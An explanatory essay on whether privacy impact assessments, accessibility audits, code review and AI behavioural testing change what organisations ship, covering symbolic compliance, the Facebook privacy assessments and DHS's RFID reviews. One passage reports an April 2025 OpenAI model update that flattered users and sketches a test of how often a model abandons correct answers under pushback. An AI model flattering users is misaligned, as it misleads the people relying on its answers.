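# Turning AI principles into engineering review that changes behaviour

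## What it means to review software against a principle

Organisations that build software often publish principles about how their products should treat people, such as respecting privacy, being accessible and not flattering the user. These principles are general and leave open what to build. To make their products follow a principle, companies and government agencies set up reviews, in which somebody compares a planned or finished system with the principle and reports where the system does not follow it. Privacy offices have run such reviews since the 1990s, accessibility specialists since around 2000, and AI developers now do something similar for the behaviour of their models. Some reviews change what engineers build, but others only produce a document, and outsiders often cannot tell which has happened.

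### From a principle to an altered system

Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, stated the principle of privacy by default in *Privacy by Design*: "If an individual does nothing, their privacy still remains intact." If a company wants to add location sharing to its messaging app, somebody first has to turn this principle into a requirement specific enough that two engineers would agree on whether the app meets it. The requirement might be that sharing stays off until the user switches it on, and that the company deletes location records after 30 days. The team then needs a check, such as an automated test that creates a new account and fails if sharing is on. Someone with the power to hold the release decides what to do about the result. Finally, an engineer edits the app, and users receive a version with sharing off.

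The chain therefore runs from principle to requirement, check, decision and altered system, and a company can still produce a completed review when any of these steps fails. The team may write a requirement so loose ("users have appropriate control over their location") that any design satisfies it. The requirement may be precise but the check too narrow, as when a test on new accounts misses an upgrade that turns sharing on for existing ones. The app may fail the test and a manager may release it anyway, because the launch date is fixed and the privacy reviewer can only advise. Or everyone may agree on a fix that no engineer makes.

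Turning a principle into specific requirements is hard. In *Operationalizing Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian (2012) conceded that there was no "one-size-fits-all" answer to what developers specifically need to build, and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon write a comprehensive set of privacy requirements. She left that work to the business and application owners who instruct developers.

### Three older practices

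A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a written analysis of a project's effects on privacy and of ways to reduce them. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, traced the idea partly to the environmental impact statements that the United States began to require for major projects in 1970, and dated common use of the term to the mid-1990s. The US tax agency published its first PIA in 1996, according to *Privacy Impact Assessments*, a guide by EPIC, a campaign group that has sued several agencies over missing PIAs. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 extended the practice across the federal government. Before an agency starts a new electronic collection of identifiable information from ten or more people, it must conduct a PIA, have its chief information officer or an equivalent official review it, and make it public. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),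 *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a similar data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), explains that an organisation that cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before going ahead.

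Privacy by design is the doctrine that developers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. Cavoukian says she developed it almost 20 years before 2012. Her seven principles are to prevent harm instead of repairing it, to make privacy the default, to embed it in the design, to keep full functionality without trading privacy away ("positive-sum, not zero-sum"), to secure data from collection to destruction, to stay open to verification, and to respect the user. An engineer can write a test for the default setting fairly easily, but it is much less clear how to test for "positive-sum, not zero-sum". Article 25 of the GDPR turned part of the doctrine into law. Organisations must take technical and organisational measures to put data protection principles into effect, and must by default process only the personal data that each purpose needs. The first duty is subject to considerations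 such as the state of the art and the cost of implementation, so competent lawyers can disagree about what it requires of a particular app. Privacy by design also does not set a single point for review, and in practice organisations often use a privacy impact assessment (PIA) to provide one, as the Australian privacy regulator, OAIC, recommends.

Accessibility audits start from much more concrete material. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are a standard for making web content usable by disabled people. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first edition of the current series in December 2008. W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* lists four principles in version 2.2 (content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust), with 13 guidelines under them and testable success criteria under those, graded A, AA and AAA. One AA criterion for perceivable content is a contrast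 ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. A conformance audit checks whether a product meets each criterion. The levels are cumulative, so a site that claims AA must meet every A and AA criterion, as the accessibility organisation WebAIM notes. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress added in 1986 and strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to use accessible technology, and its current standards incorporate WCAG 2.0. The European Accessibility Act took effect on 28 June 2025 and covers services including banking, public transport and digital platforms, according to the European Commission (2025). Most organisations use WCAG and a related European standard to meet it.

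WCAG thus gives engineers the requirement and much of the check, whereas privacy law largely leaves each organisation to write both. This should make accessibility the easier case, but good criteria do not fix problems in the later steps. Compliance with Section 508 was still "well below expectations" after more than 20 years, according to the US government's own report for the 2023 fiscal year (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024).

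### How changes enter software

Engineers usually keep changing a product after they build it, and a colleague can review each proposed edit before it takes effect. Programmers call the proposal a pull request, and the line-by-line comparison of old and new text a diff. GitHub, a code-hosting service, describes the process in *About pull requests*. An engineer proposes the edit on a separate copy of the code, reviewers discuss it line by line, and automated checks run against it. The engineer revises the edit in response, and someone merges it into the main version once the required reviews and checks are satisfied.

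A gate is a point that a change or release cannot pass without approval. Google requires several approvals for any change, including one from another engineer, who confirms that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and one from an owner of that part of the codebase. As Google describes them, neither of these approvals is about a principle such as privacy, although a reviewer who happened to notice a problem could raise it. According to *Critique*, Google's description of its review tool, the author of a change has to address unresolved comments, but can do so either by editing the code or by replying and marking the comment as resolved. A record of resolved comments therefore does not show that the code was changed.

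PIAs and pull requests also differ in scale, since a PIA covers a project and a pull request may cover only three lines. The US Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002* page summarizes Section 208 as extending to "substantial changes" to existing systems, so somebody has to decide which edits are substantial. Fifty small edits can add up to a system that the original assessment no longer describes.

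### What changes in an AI system

In an AI product, an engineer can alter how the system treats people without touching ordinary code at all.

| What the team edits | Example | What a reviewer can learn from the edit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Code around the model | Storing conversations for later use | Most of the effect |
| System prompt: standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation | A new line telling the assistant to match the user's mood | The wording, but not how the model will respond to it |
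| Reward signal: the score that makes some answers likelier during training | Giving weight to users' approval ratings | The formula; the effect appears only after training |
| Training data | Adding customer-service transcripts | A sample, since the whole is usually too large to read |
| Tool permissions: what the AI may do outside the conversation | Letting it send email without confirmation | What it can now do, but not how often it will |
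| Model version | Moving to the supplier's newer model | Very little; the diff may be a single name |

Line-by-line reading works well for the first row and becomes less useful with each row after it. If a supplier updates a rented model without changing its name, the company renting it may not even get a diff.

The principles for reviewing such changes increasingly come from behaviour documents, which developers publish to describe how their AI should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are the main current examples. Both include broad aims, such as honesty, that are as open as anything in Cavoukian's list. They also include more definite guidance that is already close to a requirement, such as whose instructions should prevail when a business and its customer want different things. Publishing a behaviour document does not ensure that changes are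 checked against it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users, although the Model Spec already contained a rule against flattery.

To check a change against a rule like that, a team needs a behavioural test, which is a set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule that measures how often an AI does what a principle requires or forbids. For flattery, a tester might take 200 questions that the model answers correctly, have a simulated user object to each answer without giving a reason, and count how often the model abandons the right answer. Say the current version abandons 12 right answers and the proposed one abandons 30. The reviewers can now weigh that increase, which they would not have found by reading the edit. They also have to choose how many failures are too many, because a behavioural test produces a rate, while an ordinary software test usually passes or fails.

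### What counts as success

A review succeeds to the extent that it makes the shipped product follow the principle more closely than it otherwise would have. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have shipped without the review. A review can get too much credit if engineers had already planned to fix a problem before the reviewer reported it. It can also get too little, because a team that expects a strict reviewer may drop a bad idea early and leave nothing for the review to find.

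The measures can differ widely. Suppose an agency completes assessments for all 100 of its projects. The assessors report 60 problems, and developers correct 15, including ten they had already planned to fix. The completion rate is 100%, and the fix rate, the share of reported problems that are then corrected, is 25%. The review accounts for the other five corrections and for any problems the developers avoided because they expected a review.

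Reviewers can get some grip on the missing product by keeping the version that a team first submitted and comparing it with the one that shipped. A stronger method is to introduce the review in some teams before others and compare their products. Few organisations do either, so most evidence comes from the following measures, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. Forms completed, meaning the share of projects with a finished assessment or audit report. This establishes that somebody filled in the form.
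2. Problems found. A reviewer who reports a real problem has at least looked at the system. The count is hard to interpret, though, because it rises both when reviewers get better and when products get worse.
3. The fix rate, which is the first measure to reach the product. Teams can inflate it by reporting only what is easy to fix, or by counting a closed comment as a correction.
4. Recorded design changes: the design before review, the design after it, and the reason for the difference. These records come closest to the definition of success, and can capture a decision to drop a feature altogether, which a list of defects would probably miss.
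5. Effects on users, such as whether fewer people expose their location by accident, whether blind customers can complete a purchase, or whether the AI flatters people less in real use. This is what the principle was for. It is also expensive to measure, and plenty besides the review can move it.

Completion rates are the easiest of these measures to collect and the least informative. Clarke found the same problem with the environmental statements that came before PIAs. Where a law required only that someone prepare a statement, damaging projects could still win approval in many ways, and the people affected grew cynical. The US tax agency's guidelines used the word "completion" of a PIA where he would have expected "conduct", and he took this as a sign that the agency saw a PIA as a product rather than a process that influences design. British Columbia had about 150 PIA summaries in its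 database by the end of 2007, but by his account they were little more than checks of compliance with one statute. He also thought that requiring a PIA for every project would backfire by encouraging people to fill in checklists without thinking about the issues.

OAIC advises organisations to carry out a PIA early enough to influence the project, but an assessment written the week before launch adds as much to the completion rate as one written at the planning stage. Changing the design is also not always the official aim. The US Department of Justice says the purpose of a PIA is to demonstrate that developers have incorporated privacy protections.

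A low completion rate, however, is informative, because an assessment that was never produced cannot have changed anything. EPIC learned through a lawsuit filed in 2015 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had produced no PIA for its licence plate reader programme. EPIC also credits the 2002 law with often forcing agencies to tell the public about new collections of data, which is useful even when the design stays the same.

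European regulators are now working on the form itself. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a common DPIA template for consultation. According to EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the template is meant to help organisations structure and evidence their assessments, and leaves the method of analysis to them. The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU law, would have the board write EU-wide lists of when a DPIA is necessary, along with a template and a methodology, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In October 2026 EU governments agreed their negotiating position on simplifying data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A shared template should make assessments easier to compare, but there is little measurement of whether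 it makes them more likely to change a system. Only four of the 45 studies of PIAs in practice that Iwaya and colleagues collected were quantitative.

There are three main views of why some reviews change products and others do not. The most sceptical is that reviews mostly produce symbolic compliance, meaning procedures and documents that managers, regulators and courts accept as proof that an organisation follows a rule, whether or not its systems do. A more hopeful view is that reviews work when reviewers have the authority to stop or reshape a project and people outside the organisation can scrutinise their work. The third view, held by engineers, is that a principle has little effect until somebody turns it into concrete checks within the ordinary work of building software, which a change must pass before it is merged.

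## The view that reviews mostly produce proof of compliance

Sceptics about reviews usually blame companies' incentives rather than lazy or dishonest reviewers. They argue that a company subject to a rule mainly needs to prove that it complies, and that producing a document is an easier way to do this than changing a product. If regulators and courts accept the document, the company has little reason to do more. The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman developed this argument by studying job discrimination in the United States, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman later applied it to privacy.

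### How a procedure comes to stand in for a rule

Edelman wanted to know why American workplaces were still so unequal 50 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that courts had come to treat employers' own anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that the employers obeyed the law, even where they still failed to hire or promote minorities. She called this legal endogeneity ("endogenous" means coming from within), because the organisations that a law should control end up deciding what it means. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes her theory as having six stages.

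The process starts with a vague rule. Title VII of the Act forbids employers to discriminate, but it contains no definition of discrimination or test for courts to recognise it. The Supreme Court then gave employers a reason to invest in procedures. A 1998 decision let an employer defend itself against a harassment claim by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered.

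Human resources managers and company lawyers then have to work out what the rule requires. Their job is to protect the employer, so they tend to treat the law as a risk of lawsuits and aim to reduce that risk rather than discrimination. They write policies, appoint diversity officers and set up complaints procedures, and their counterparts at other companies copy these measures.

In the fourth stage, people apply the law through these procedures. An employee who believes her manager passed her over because of her sex takes her complaint to a diversity officer, who may send it to an in-house panel. Everyone who decides what the law means in her case works for the company. If she goes to court anyway, the company can point to its procedures, and the argument shifts from whether it discriminated to whether the procedures were adequate. Finally, judges defer to the procedures. Edelman found that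 judges at first only mentioned them, later treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually sometimes accepted their existence as enough to show that the company had not discriminated.

A company can get this far with a policy it never enforces or a diversity officer who has no power. Waldman accepts that many such procedures do some good when companies take them seriously, but a judge who looks only at the procedure cannot tell whether it works.

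Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, had made a related argument about inspectors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor cannot watch everything that happens in a hospital, so she checks whether it has procedures for controlling quality and whether staff keep records of following them. The hospital then has a reason to arrange its work so that it leaves good records. Power called such audits rituals because they reassure the public whether or not anyone has looked closely at the work. His argument helps explain how an honest, competent inspector can approve a failing organisation.

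### Waldman inside the technology companies

Edelman's theory fits privacy law well because much of that law is vague. The GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", and European regulators advised makers of internet-connected devices to "apply the principles of Privacy by Design and Privacy by Default". In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has faulted companies for not giving "adequate" notice of what they do with data, but has never defined "adequate".

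For the article, Waldman interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers, engineers and executives at firms that sell compliance software. He also ran a survey, watched product demonstrations and attended industry conferences. *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, during which he observed design work and read companies' internal procedures. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, put the number of interviews at 125.

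Waldman found the same shift that Edelman had described, from the law's purpose to the company's risk. The privacy lawyers and professionals he asked knew that the GDPR covers risks to the people whose data a company holds. But a deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the programmes he had seen dealt mainly with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

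The clearest example concerns privacy impact assessments (PIAs). In *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that two companies he observed had reduced the PIA to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. At one of them, engineers were told to "just check 'no'" in every box to indicate that their work posed no privacy risk. The lawyers and privacy staff who wrote the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy. A PIA whose answers are supplied in advance cannot find a problem, yet it would still count towards the company's completion rate.

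Waldman also spent more than a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized technology company. The team was very busy and had written many reports, policies and assessments, nearly all about giving users more choices. A review that the team called "comprehensive" had looked only at the products' privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. When team members explained why they had gone into privacy work, they described something much broader than consent buttons, and they seemed surprised when Waldman asked about the difference.

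In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman attributes this to how companies organise privacy work rather than to bad people. He argues that managers decide what the privacy team works on, its budget and whom it reports to, and that employees who do narrow work every day come to regard it as what privacy means. Ohm highlights a smaller mechanism in the book, the "access trap", in which privacy staff let most problems pass because they fear that colleagues will stop inviting them to meetings if they object too often. This is a believable account of how a team could work hard for years without changing much. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a privacy professional who says that her work matters may, on Waldman's account, have absorbed the company's view of it.

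### The outside assessments of Facebook

An outside assessor should be less exposed to these pressures. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that included deceiving users about how much of their information would stay private. It agreed to outside audits every two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018). David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". The Daily Herald reported that Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC for the work, under a process the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor.

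In its April 2017 report on the two years to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that the information covered by the FTC's order was protected. However, PwC based this opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning the programme as Facebook had described it (the full sentence is reproduced in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*).

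During those two years, Facebook learned of one of the largest known misuses of its users' data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the personal data of up to 87 million people. The data came from a personality quiz app that collected information about the people who took the quiz and their friends. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified that the company's executives found out in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC assessed. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time. The FTC had heavily redacted the report, and CBS News could not tell from it whether Facebook had informed PwC.

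The favourable opinion makes more sense given what PwC had agreed to test. Megan Gray, a lawyer and fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, examined the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). She explained that both companies had chosen a type of review called an attestation, in which the company's managers describe their privacy programme and select the criteria for judging it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the programme operates as described. In Gray's example from computer security, an assessor would check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak one.

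For the assessment that ended in February 2015, Facebook (2015) described its programme to the FTC as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. If none of those controls tracked data after it left Facebook, all 61 could have worked as described while an app developer passed users' data to a consultancy. Outsiders cannot check whether any did, because most of the controls are redacted. But Gray found no sign in the public versions that the companies mapped where personal data went, or that the assessors tested whether users had understood what they were agreeing to. She also noticed that the public version of Google's first assessment did not mention an FTC case about Google's tracking of Safari users, although the assessment covered the period of the case.

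PwC did include a caveat about device makers in its first assessment in 2013, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Some phone makers could retrieve data about users' friends, including friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. But PwC's overall verdict was favourable that year and in both later assessments. The FTC's staff read the reports, and in June 2015 and June 2017 they wrote to Facebook to ask how the assessments had dealt with companies it had bought. In reply to the first letter, PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that operated independently. The staff were right to ask what the assessment covered, but by the second letter Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica for 18 months, and the FTC had just received a report that found Facebook's privacy controls effective.

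This is close to Edelman's last stage, in which an authority accepts a company's account of its own procedures as evidence that it obeys the law. Weak oversight is another possible explanation. Waldman, citing the FTC's later complaint, says that Facebook was able to lie routinely to the agency in these assessments. If so, the assessments failed partly because PwC and the FTC lacked either the power or the will to check what Facebook told them, and a stricter arrangement might have worked better.

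After the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, a new order took effect in April 2020 that required the company to submit its choice of assessor to the FTC and the Department of Justice for approval. The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, wrote in its first report that "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's privacy programme showed that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. In a letter sent with the report, Facebook (2021) said that it had completely redesigned the programme and was already correcting some of the problems Protiviti had found. The report shows that outside assessments do not always end in approval. But Protiviti was assessing the programme's staff, documents and safeguards, and a better programme does not establish that Facebook's products treated users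 differently. Compliance was still in dispute in April 2024, when Meta (2024), as Facebook's parent company is now called, was contesting the FTC's preliminary findings and insisting that it had more than satisfied the order's requirements for the programme.

### Replies, and the limits of the interviews

Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who represented Google when the FTC investigated it in 2011, disagrees with the sceptics. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen*, he said that internal assessments "work really well" because, if they did not, employees would lose their jobs and companies would face prosecution. He added that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly, so a company of Google's size has to rely on internal assessments. That seems right, but it only shows that internal review is necessary. His claim that it works depends on penalties being large enough to worry a company,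 and Gidari himself has doubts about that. Facebook's share price rose after the $5 billion fine, and he found it "awfully hard to see how that alone is sufficient".

A better defence of internal review is that its successes are mostly invisible. If a privacy lawyer persuades a company to drop a feature at the planning stage, no journalist writes about it, whereas a failure on the scale of Cambridge Analytica makes headlines. The public record therefore makes reviews look worse than they are, by an unknown amount. But a company whose reviews never stopped anything could make the same argument. Companies could settle this by releasing records of designs before and after review, including abandoned ones.

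Waldman's interviews cannot settle the question either. He found his first interviewees through snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others, so the sample tends to consist of people who know and agree with one another. He tried to correct for this by recruiting more widely at engineering conferences and through mailing lists. Some of the interviews also came from his earlier study of engineers, *Designing Without Privacy*, so the two projects are not fully independent. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers with a reputation as leaders in the field and reached much more favourable conclusions, so the findings clearly depend a good deal on whom a researcher interviews.

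The quotations also prove less than they seem to. The 11 professionals who keep records for their own defence may also use them to improve products. The instruction to answer "no" came from one company, and nobody knows how many others do the same. Engineers who describe a review usually cannot know what the company would have built without it, or what the privacy team had already stopped elsewhere. The former Google employee who guessed that privacy staff did not want to get in the way began with "I can't say for sure".

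The final stage, deference by courts and regulators, has the least support in privacy. Waldman wrote soon after the GDPR took effect in 2018 and acknowledged that it was still difficult to assess. One of his examples is an FTC complaint mentioning that a toy retailer displayed an outside certifier's privacy seal. But the FTC later sued TRUSTe, a company that issued such seals, for failing to recheck websites every year as it had promised, so it did not simply defer to them. Solove, who discussed the book with Waldman, agrees that privacy law and compliance have significant shortcomings but still considers many privacy programmes a good thing. The interviews support that milder position at least as well as Waldman's. They show that empty reviews exist at large companies and how well-meaning people come to run them, but not how common such reviews are.

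### What the sceptics predict

If the sceptics are right, new privacy laws should lead to more documents and more people paid to produce them, and they have. By Waldman's count, an industry directory of privacy technology vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018. However, we would expect more records under almost any theory, because the laws require them. The sceptics' more distinctive prediction is that product designs will look much the same after review as before it, and that few problems will be fixed unless the correction is cheap or the problem could embarrass the company.

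The sceptics also expect no improvement from better forms. If the company with the "no" boxes replaced its chart with 20 pages of thoughtful questions, its engineers would still have a launch date, its privacy team would still answer to the same managers, and a regulator would still see only the completed form. Somebody would soon write standard answers to all 20 pages. Waldman told Solove that vendors already sell assessment forms more than half filled in. By the same reasoning, the common DPIA template that European regulators put out for consultation in 2026 should make assessments more uniform without altering many systems, and if an AI developer added a question about honesty to the form for each proposed change, the answer would be "no effect" nearly every time.

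Waldman concludes that regulators should judge companies by their products instead of relying on internal programmes, and should have the money and legal powers to monitor companies directly. If a company improved only its assessment form and then corrected many more of the problems its reviewers found, that would be strong evidence against his view.

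## The view that reviews work when reviewers have authority and outside scrutiny

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, law professors at Berkeley, agree with the sceptics that a legal duty to complete a PIA achieves little by itself. But they think the same duty can produce an empty form in one organisation and a better design in another, depending mostly on how much power the reviewer has and who outside the organisation is watching.

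Their main evidence is a comparison of two US departments in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008). Both departments were subject to the same PIA law and were considering radio frequency identification (RFID) at about the same time. RFID uses a small chip that sends data to a reader without touching it. The State Department wanted to put the chips in passports. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put them in the arrival and departure forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of a border programme called US-VISIT.

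### Two departments and one kind of chip

The passport chip would hold the information on the passport's data page and a digital copy of the holder's photograph. The obvious danger was skimming, in which someone with a reader picks up the data without the holder's knowledge. A skimmer could track or identify the holder, and an attacker might only need to learn that the holder was American. State Department staff were already discussing skimming in January 2003, according to documents the department later had to release.

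None of this appeared in the department's PIA, which had seven paragraphs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the PIA law, requires agencies to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and explain their final choice. State's PIA identified no privacy risks, discussed no alternatives and did not mention the chip. The department asked for tests of the chip's vulnerability only in February 2005, several months after it had finished the PIA. That month it also published a proposed rule for the new passport, and argued that the data did not need encryption because it was already visible on the data page. This argument is weak against skimming, because a thief with a reader does not need to open the passport.

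Critics attacked the proposal, and the final rule was quite different. The department added shielding material to the cover, a code that lets only authorised readers unlock the data, and encryption of the transmission. The rollout slipped by a year. But the department never examined whether a radio chip was still the right choice given the cost of this protection.

DHS published two PIAs for US-VISIT in 2004. Bamberger and Mulligan put their combined length at 48 single-spaced pages in the introduction, but later give lengths of eight and 33 pages, a total of 41. The PIAs described the system's architecture, where data would flow and who would have access to it, and included charts that matched each privacy threat with a measure against it. The department's chief privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, who wanted to know how visitors could correct mistakes in their records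 and how long DHS would keep the data. Bamberger and Mulligan say that later PIAs and the final design reflected such comments. The chip would hold only a number pointing to a record in a DHS database, so a skimmer would not get the visitor's name or photograph.

DHS may not have been required to do any of this, because US-VISIT tracked foreign visitors and OMB let agencies decide whether to extend PIAs to information about foreigners.

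### How the authors explain the difference

Neither department was under much pressure from above. President Bush had not kept the post of chief privacy counsellor at OMB, and the work had passed to a policy analyst with limited authority to challenge agencies. Nobody had challenged a PIA in court. Bamberger and Mulligan searched ten years of the Congressional Record and found 49 mentions of PIAs but no discussion of them on the floor. So they looked for an explanation inside the departments.

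The most visible difference was Nuala O'Connor Kelly, DHS's first chief privacy officer. When Congress created DHS in 2002, it required the department to appoint a senior privacy official, a first for a federal agency. Kelly reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, and belonged to his senior team. The law required her to report to Congress every year, which she interpreted as a right to address Congress independently. During her tenure, neither DHS nor the White House had editorial control over her office's PIAs. This gave her leverage inside the department, because a manager who ignored her might have to explain himself to Congress or the press.

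The State Department's senior privacy official was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. When he left in May 2005 to become an ambassador, his post stayed empty for more than a year. Some of the civil servants who ran the privacy programme had impressive experience, but none had Kelly's status.

Kelly also hired an unusual mix of lawyers, technologists and people who had worked on privacy with companies. Most agencies' privacy offices had grown out of offices that handled records requests and legal notices, and a lawyer who checks notices has little reason to ask from what distance a stranger could read a chip. Kelly placed some privacy officers inside operating units, including US-VISIT, where they were more likely to hear about a design before it was final.

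Finally, Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up an outside advisory committee, made up mostly of experts from companies and universities. It met every three months, set its own agenda and called in officials to explain their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on why this might help. People who must justify a decision to an audience whose views they do not know tend to anticipate objections and become more willing to revise their first impressions.

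The history of environmental impact statements supports the argument about outside pressure. Many agencies resisted the statements at first. Then courts began to issue injunctions against agencies that had not prepared them properly, and a White House council wrote increasingly detailed guidelines and coordinated the agencies' work. Agency employees credit this oversight with making environmental concerns a normal part of decisions. An injunction could hold up a project for months, so project managers had good reason to listen to environmental specialists before anybody sued.

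### How much two cases can prove

The comparison is suggestive, but the departments differed in other ways. DHS was brand new, so Kelly could help shape its routines, while State's were long established. US-VISIT was a large new system and naturally took more pages to describe than a new passport component. The passport also used a short-range chip, while DHS tested a long-range type designed for tracking goods. Bamberger and Mulligan started with a good PIA and a bad one and then looked for differences between the departments, which will nearly always turn up something. Part of their account of Kelly's office also comes from an interview with Kelly.

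The advisory committee cannot have improved either of the US-VISIT PIAs, because DHS named its members in February 2005, after both documents, although it may have influenced later work. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, praised "a high-quality PIA" in a letter of February 2004, but DHS did not finish its feasibility study of the radio chips until January 2005. The PIA that the letter praised was not early, since Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the PIA law, had complained in December 2003 that DHS had not conducted and published an assessment of US-VISIT's biometric technology.

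It is also unclear what the US-VISIT review changed. Bamberger and Mulligan write that the design reflected critics' comments, but they do not name a feature that DHS altered as a result. The design change at State is much clearer, since the proposed passport had no encryption and the final one did. That change came through public comments on the proposed rule, which State had to publish and open to comment, and not through the PIA. This supports the claim about outside scrutiny better than the claim about a powerful reviewer. It also fits Bamberger and Mulligan's warning that comments on a nearly finished project tend to produce marginal revisions, since the critics got a shield for the chip but did not get State to reconsider using a chip.

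DHS then dropped its radio chips altogether. In February 2007 Michael Chertoff, who had succeeded Ridge, told Congress that the scheme could not achieve its main purpose. The readers had been unreliable in tests, and a chip in a paper form cannot establish that the person leaving the country is the one who entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process made this easier to see because it led people to examine the programme's aims and performance. They may be right, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had reported the same flaw a month earlier, and an auditor could have found it without considering privacy.

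A later project is better evidence of what DHS's privacy office could do. In 2006 State and DHS proposed a passport card for Americans who cross land borders, again with a radio chip. GAO's *DHS Privacy Office* (2007) reports that DHS's policy staff credited the privacy office with the decision to keep personal information off the chip, which would transmit only a random number. This credit is fairly believable because it comes from a different office. But the departments still chose a long-range chip, which a reader could pick up from as far as 20 feet away. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on Card Format Passport; Changes to Passport Fee Schedule* (2007) pointed out that somebody could still use the number to track the cardholder. The group quoted a white paper from DHS's own US-VISIT study, which had described such chips as insecure and warned that they cannot tell an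 authorised reader from a rogue one.

The office did better when it could cite a formal promise. DHS had agreed with the European Union to limit the airline passenger data it collected to 34 items. Kelly's office reviewed whether the border agency was complying, told it to delete everything else, and verified that it had done so by August 2005.

### Federal completion rates

DHS looked like one of the worst agencies in the government when judged only by completed PIAs. Bamberger and Mulligan reproduce agencies' self-reported figures for fiscal year 2006. Overall, 16% of the systems that needed a PIA lacked a complete or current one, but the rate varied greatly between agencies.

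| Agency | Covered systems without a compliant PIA |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 76% |
| Defense | 63% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 52% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 50% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 43% |
| Transportation | 17% |

State claimed to have PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, an impossible figure that the authors attribute to a difference in terminology. Half of the PIAs listed on its website were unpublished.

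DHS's figure was so bad partly because its privacy office had searched for systems that needed a PIA. The office developed a six-question form, which DHS required for every system from January 2006. The number of systems it knew needed a PIA rose from 46 in the 2005 fiscal year to 143 in 2006. The office published 11 PIAs in 2004, 19 in 2005 and 25 in 2006, according to Washington Technology's *DHS still faces substantial privacy assessment backlog* (2007). Each took about six months. Still, publishing 25 PIAs in a year when 143 systems needed one left most of those systems unexamined, however good the 25 were. DHS also developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks, and later suspended it.

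Official ratings did little to distinguish good PIAs from bad ones. Schwartz, then vice president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Senate in 2008 (*Passport Files*) that most of State's PIAs were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at DHS. State's one-page PIA for a large consular database listed several outside agencies with access but omitted DHS, even though parts of DHS described that access in their own documents. The ratings put DHS at "good" and State at "satisfactory" because they depended only on the number of PIAs completed. Schwartz added that even agencies with thorough PIAs too often completed them after approving the project. His organisation had also written the letter praising US-VISIT's PIA, so DHS's good reputation depends rather heavily on one group's judgement.

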